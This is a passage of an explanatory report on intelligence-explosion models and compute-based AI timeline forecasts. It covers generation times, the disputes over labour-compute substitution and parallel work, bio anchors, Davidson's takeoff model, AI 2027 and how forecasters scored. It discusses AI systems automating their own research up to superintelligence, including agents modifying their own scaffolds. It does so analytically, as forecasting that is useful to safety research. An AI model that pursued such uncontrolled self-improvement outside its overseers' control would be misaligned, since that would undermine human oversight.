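These models treat improvement as continuous, but a laboratory must finish one system before it can use that system to build the next. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time. He proves that capability can go to infinity by a finite date only if the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total, while the gains from those rounds still add up to infinity.

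Suppose the first round takes 90 days and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds would then take 90, 45, 22.5 days and so on, and infinitely many would fit into 180 days. If the times instead fell to a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first, their sum would grow without limit, so capability would stay finite on every date. It would also stay finite if every round took at least some minimum time, however large the gains were.

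Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as an agent changing its own scaffold, take only seconds, but he expects these to run out of improvements unless the underlying model changes too. In the best path he can see for an explosion, growth therefore speeds up as AI shortens each round, settles into a fast exponential once rounds cannot get shorter, and finally levels off.

His result rules out infinite progress but not dangerously fast progress. If the rounds in the example halved in length until they reached a minimum of 10 days, a laboratory could complete 23 of them in a year. If each round doubled efficiency, efficiency would rise about 8 million-fold that year, compared with 16-fold if every round took 90 days.

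The result also limits what measurements can establish. If capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the one after, the usual growth equation would suggest that it will reach infinity in a finite time, but that pattern can continue forever without doing so. A loop strength above 1 today also does not show that it will stay above 1. Ord treats such a measurement as limited evidence and recommends that laboratories also report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

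### Would it end after a tenfold gain?

According to Davidson and Houlden, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett accept that software could speed up its own progress but doubt that the effect would last for more than about a tenfold gain in efficiency. Davidson and Houlden expect it to last for several tenfold gains.

The value of ρ, which measures how well labour can replace experimental compute, could explain much of this gap. Davidson and Houlden assume a ρ of 0, so more labour always helps. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, 900 times as much labour would make software research only 4.8 times as fast, less than the sixfold speed-up needed for three years' progress in one year. With ρ at −0.2, research would be about 10 times as fast, which is enough for five years' progress.

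The best reply to Erdil and Barnett is Davidson's argument that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. This holds unless experiments have to grow along with the largest models. Even if a low ceiling limited research to several times today's speed, staying at that speed for a few years could raise efficiency far more than tenfold, though without the continuing acceleration that defines an explosion.

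### Friction

Nathan Lambert expects AI to become central to AI development without causing a runaway process. In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, he argues that friction reduces the gain from each round of self-improvement, so in hindsight progress will look more like a straight line than an exponential.

He thinks the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can lower a single test score, but building a leading model means balancing many goals. In post-training, he says, more than 90 percent of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance, particularly in gaining it without making the model worse at other things. Epoch AI's test, in which agents failed to match a recent human training method, supports him on this point.

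Even the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, agrees in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. The disagreement is about how soon that will change.

Lambert's most general objection is that he expects the benefit of adding more agents to run out. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Copies of the same model also tend to propose similar solutions.

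Phil Trammell gives this argument a more exact form. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that progress also depends on how well researchers can divide up their work and combine the results. He calls the means of doing this parallelisation technology and describes three possibilities:

- If it improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual forecasts hold.
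- If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

Trammell's analysis also contains the best reply to Lambert. New AI researchers can start with everything their predecessors knew and share code and results immediately, while people need years of education. Developers may also learn to make agents think less alike. Switching to AI researchers could therefore greatly increase the number who can usefully work together, though Trammell expects this increase to happen only once and a limit to remain. Lambert's argument may not apply to agents that direct each other, even if it is right about one person directing today's agents.

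Lambert adds that people will keep deciding who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute. This is an obstacle to the scenario Davidson and Houlden simulate, because they assume that people never delay the process. But it depends on what companies and governments choose to do, so neither a growth equation nor data on compute can predict it.

### The missing explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates from the record so far that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2. He uses the framework of Cunningham and colleagues, whose own estimate is 0.6. The gap between the two estimates is no larger than the uncertainty about how much AI helps researchers. For example, if AI had only doubled researchers' output over the same 16 points, Greenblatt's formula would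 lower the strength to about 0.15.

Naam also wrote in September that he saw no signs of runaway acceleration, and that keeping up the pace was taking exponentially more resources. The strongest evidence against the first claim came out in November. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in a year as they used to in two. This makes it hard to argue that nothing has sped up, at least at Anthropic. But it doesn't refute Naam's main argument, because progress can double in speed while the loop stays below 1.

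Naam's estimate is also an average over recent years, and the loop may be getting stronger. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

### Which inputs could compute data settle?

The models disagree less about the mathematics than about a few inputs, and laboratories already have some of the missing numbers in their accounts.

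| Input | Why it matters | Would better compute data settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Moves today's loop from 0.2 to 1.2 | Largely, with tests at fixed scale |
| Growth of research inputs | Can move Tadepalli's efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8 | Largely, together with staff figures |
| Share of research spending on inference | Gives one estimate of how much better AI adds to research | Yes |
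| How well labour replaces experiments | Decides whether 900 times the labour speeds research up 5-fold or 15-fold | Only with controlled experiments |
| Research gain per capability point | Has to reach about 15 percent for today's loop to sustain itself | No; it takes trials with researchers |
| Limits on parallel work | Could turn an explosion into steady growth | No; it takes trials with many agents |
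| Shortest possible generation time | Rules infinite growth in or out | Partly; records show current times but not the minimum |
| Distance to the limits of software | Determines how long an acceleration could last | Only in small part |

Measuring efficiency growth would require laboratories to publish the training compute of recent models, the inference compute needed for a fixed level of performance, and tests of old and new methods at the same scale. If efficiency were growing slowly, an acceleration would be much less likely under all three models. If it were growing quickly, the forecast would depend more on experiments and the limits to parallel work.

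Some of the other inputs would not be expensive to study. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when adding agents stops helping. To study the balance between labour and compute, Cunningham and colleagues suggest an even cheaper first step, which is for laboratories to ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both.

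## How well have earlier forecasts built on compute done?

Researchers have predicted human-level AI from trends in computing power since the last century. Most of the dates they gave are still in the future, but many of their assumptions about chips, spending and software were about years that have now passed. Comparing those assumptions with what happened shows which inputs forecasters have tended to get wrong.

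### Moravec's comparison with the brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's speed from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

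1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so scaling up an estimate for the retina gives 10^14 instructions a second for the whole brain. Moravec predicted from past prices that computers this fast would be cheap by the 2020s.

He made no separate forecast for software, because he thought the pace of AI progress depended on how quickly researchers got faster computers. Between 1960 and 1990, computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers mostly worked on machines that did about a million instructions a second, and the field made little progress. Once their computers began to double in speed every year, programs started to recognise speech and steer cars.

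The hardware prediction has held up well. Moravec expected human-like machines to make economic sense once they cost less than people. Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* estimates that one H100 chip, which rents for about $2 an hour, can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5, so each worker costs about 20 cents an hour. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also lists Moravec among the early forecasters whose predictions look good compared with their contemporaries'.

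But a computer as fast as a brain still has to learn what a person knows. At the speed Moravec estimated, a brain performs about 10^23 operations in its first 30 years. OpenAI used roughly that much compute to train GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-3 was far less capable than a 30-year-old. The software of the time learned far less from the same compute, so a forecast also needed an estimate of training compute.

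### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In her model, this happens when

spending × operations per dollar ≥ operations needed with 2020 methods ÷ software gains since 2020

Nobody knew how many operations such a system would need. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* explains that Cotra combined six estimates, which she called anchors, based on analogies with biology. One was based on the amount of computation a brain does over a lifetime, and another on the amount animal brains have done over the course of evolution.

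For software, Cotra assumed that the compute needed would halve every 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor. Her main evidence was Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's study of AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, developers could match its performance with 44 times less compute, a halving every 16 months. She expected slower progress towards transformative AI because researchers cannot directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet, and because such a system might require advances on several problems at once. She wrote that she had spent less time on software progress than on any of the model's other main inputs.

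In 2020, Ajeya Cotra's median date for transformative AI was around 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040, largely because she had come to think that an AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to start the transformation. She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar could buy in 2020, which was nearly ten times her estimate.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model uses Cotra's approach to training requirements and adds a feedback loop between AI and research. It divides hardware and software research into many tasks, and AI can do more of them as effective compute rises. This automation speeds up the research, which raises effective compute further.

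The model depends heavily on the gap between the effective compute needed to automate 20 percent of tasks and that needed to automate all of them. Davidson's central estimate of this gap was a factor of 10,000. Before counting any feedback, crossing it would take about seven years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year, and about four if it grew 10.7-fold.

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, reports that Davidson's additions moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer measurements from Epoch AI into Davidson's model and got a date of about 2030, compared with the model's original central prediction of 2040. Faster growth in compute and software moved the date to 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's guess that the AI systems of 2024 could already do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Working upwards from those systems, he estimated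 that full automation would take several thousand times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed.

### Which growth rates were wrong?

Alexander uses Crox's comparison to explain why both earlier forecasts gave such late dates.

| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI measured |
|---|---|---|
| Physical training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
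| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson came close in predicting how much companies would spend and how cheap chips would become. They did not account for training runs getting longer, which explains some of the error in physical compute. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the error in effective compute came from software and the rest from physical compute.

The effect on a forecast date is large. Suppose effective compute must grow by 12 orders of magnitude, roughly the increase Alexander mentions, and growth rates stay constant.

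| Growth rates used | Years needed |
|---|---|
| Both as expected | 22 |
| Only physical compute corrected | 18 |
| Only software corrected | 13 |
| Both corrected | 12 |

Cotra's tenfold underestimate of compute per dollar matters much less in this calculation. At 3.6-fold growth a year, it adds less than two years.

Alexander blames the software error on the choice of AlexNet, because image recognition was a fairly easy task where researchers had already made the simplest efficiency gains, while frontier models still had much more room to improve. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained at the time that Cotra based this input on a single paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, later argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for uncertain inputs. If Cotra had given software progress a wide range, a sensitivity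 analysis could have shown how much the forecast date depended on it.

Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors themselves and expected a new kind of AI whose advantages nobody could express as a multiple of compute. Alexander thinks no such AI has appeared so far. The closest were the reasoning models that arrived in 2024, and he doubts they contributed much to the error.

Compute and software progress are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Gundlach's experiments imply that pretraining methods improved only about 1.5-fold a year at small scale, close to the 1.3-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected. Much of the faster progress at the frontier may therefore have come from improvements that help more at larger scale. Cotra and Davidson treated compute and software as separate factors, so their models could not represent this effect.

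The error in physical compute may also be smaller than it looks, because public estimates of training compute have tended to be too high. If training compute had grown 2.8-fold a year from GPT-3's level, the largest runs would now use roughly 10^26 operations. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than that.

### AI 2027

In April 2025, AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published AI 2027, a scenario that describes month by month how a fictional leading company automates its research. AI 2027 bases its date on METR's time horizons rather than on the brain. It extends the trend in those horizons until AI could replace a company's programmers, then adjusts the date for changes in research inputs and for AI's own contribution to research. With median inputs, the result is 2027 or 2028.

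The scenario's speed-up factor covers algorithmic progress alone. A factor of 1.5 means a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. In the scenario, the factor is 1.5 in early 2026, about 2 by the end of the year, and 3 in January 2027.

METR estimates that Anthropic has been progressing about twice as fast as before, but that includes progress from training compute as well as software. To isolate software, suppose it supplied between half and two-thirds of earlier progress. If AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guesses, it made software progress 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. If AI caused 44 percent of it, which is Tadepalli's figure, the factor is 1.7 to 1.9. The scenario's figures for 2026 were therefore about right for Anthropic, or slightly low, at least on the well-specified tasks METR measured.

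According to an AI Futures Project update cited in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), events overall have moved 70 to 90 percent as quickly as in the scenario. Over 18 months, that is a delay of about two to five months. Revenue has been higher than in the scenario. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, while the scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion. The scenario describes the path its authors thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so a delay of a few months is consistent with their expectations.

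A widely read 2025 critique by the blogger titotal objected to how AI 2027 extrapolated time horizons, the length of tasks AI can handle. In one version of its model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The doubling times then add up to ten times the first one, so the horizon becomes infinite by a fixed date, wherever it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the horizon grows from one hour to 2,000 hours in 31 months, and from one second to 2,000 hours in 41 months. Starting from a horizon 3,600 times shorter therefore delays the forecast by only ten months, compared with more than four years if the doubling time were constant. The predicted date depends much more on the assumed shape of the curve than on what AI can do today.

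AI Futures Project still defends curves of this kind. It argues that AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, and that the horizon must then be infinite. A reader of Todd's essay replied that people do not learn this way. A junior programmer who becomes good at tasks lasting several weeks is not automatically as good as a senior one at planning a project that takes years. AI Futures Project's argument also doesn't show when the curve should start to bend upwards, and a forecast for the next few years depends on that timing.

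### The AI Futures Model

The group replaced its timelines model in December 2025. In the new version, users can choose an exponential curve or an even slower one, and the horizon depends on effective compute instead of calendar time. The horizon grows more slowly if growth in compute or staff slows, and faster if AI speeds up research.

The model first predicts when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding. Researchers can then implement experiments much faster, although a shortage of compute limits how many they can run. The model then predicts when AI will match the best human researcher's "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. By then, AI can do all of AI research.

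After that, the outcome depends on whether research taste improves quickly enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find. This resembles the condition that r must exceed 1, but the gain comes from better judgement instead of more copies. The AI Futures Project considers this a more useful way to think about an explosion than efficiency trends. Some simulations go from full automation of research to superintelligence in months, while in others progress slows until more compute is available.

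The new model predicted full automation of coding in about 2032, roughly 3 to 5 years later than the old one. The group attributed the change more to better modelling than to new evidence, and in large part to smaller speed-ups before coding is fully automated. Only some of the inputs come from data, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Eli Lifland, one of the modellers, set his own median at mid-2032, later than the model's late 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model and possible data shortages. His 80 percent range runs from 2027 to 2085. He gave a 30 percent chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 60 percent chance within three years.

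The lower expectations for early speed-ups now look too cautious. In spring 2026, the group told Todd that it thought AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, which he converts into overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the model put takeoff about two years after that point. METR's later estimate of about 2 covers the period since October 2025, including that spring. Even if AI made overall progress only 1.4 times as fast, as Tadepalli's calculation suggests, the 40% gain was twice the 20% implied by the spring estimate. The model's later dates could still be right, because AI coding may speed up research well before AI can take over all of it.

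### How forecasters scored

Few people predicted the progress of the past 18 months. Todd compared what happened with forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events), AI researchers, company leaders and himself.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 percent by the end of 2026 | 94 percent by September 2026 |
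| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 percent by the end of 2026 | 53 percent by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80 percent success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solving a famous open mathematics problem | AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

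Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers were more accurate, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Advances that the leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

Some forecasts were accurate, and others may have been too high. Todd's revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, but he correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. Forecasters expected a score of 40 percent on FrontierMath by the end of that year, and the best model scored 40.7 percent. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 percentage points too low. The large errors therefore came mainly from longer-range forecasts or forecasts that ran into 2026.

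Todd gives two reasons for his errors, neither of which was about the number of chips. First, he hedged between the old trend in AI capabilities and the faster one that began in 2024. Second, he read percentages as if they rose in a straight line. When scores are low, a rise from 2 to 4 percent can represent as much progress as a rise from 10 to 20 percent, because each is a doubling.

### Forecasts of an acceleration

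METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute that asked directly about acceleration. Eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. At 10.7-fold a year, six years of growth is more than a millionfold. The experts' median estimate was 20 percent, and the superforecasters' was 8 percent.

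Both groups thought that physical compute was unlikely to accelerate sharply and that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to do so. Assuming AI did better than people on month-long, open-ended research projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18 percent, close to the experts' 20.5 percent. Assuming it did better on day-long research tasks made little difference, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

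The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use in a single year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. The gap remained even under a tenfold acceleration. There were 18 participants, and some of their estimates differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily have been different.

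The acceleration question is still open. The threshold is a threefold pace for two years, and METR has measured about a twofold pace at one company, Anthropic, for one year. However, METR's comparison period began in March 2024, around when progress across the field had already sped up. Measured against 2018–2024, the recent pace may be more than twofold, and so closer to the threshold.

### What recent forecasters missed

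Since 2025, the hardest thing to predict has been how useful AI would be to researchers at a given level of capability. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered from 25 to 15 percent his probability that AI research would be fully automated by the start of 2029. He had expected progress to be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he said he now expected it to be considerably faster.

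One of his main errors was to underestimate AI on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had thought its time horizon on these would be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long. A laboratory can break much of its work into tasks like these, so AI was speeding up research at a lower level of general capability than he had expected.

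Focusing on compute could also lead forecasters to the wrong explanation. When Claude Mythos Preview came out ahead of Anthropic's trend in spring 2026, Todd thought the most likely causes were chance or an unusually large increase in training compute. He thought AI was helping researchers too little to explain the jump. METR's October assessment gave evidence that neither chance nor training compute explained the wider acceleration well.
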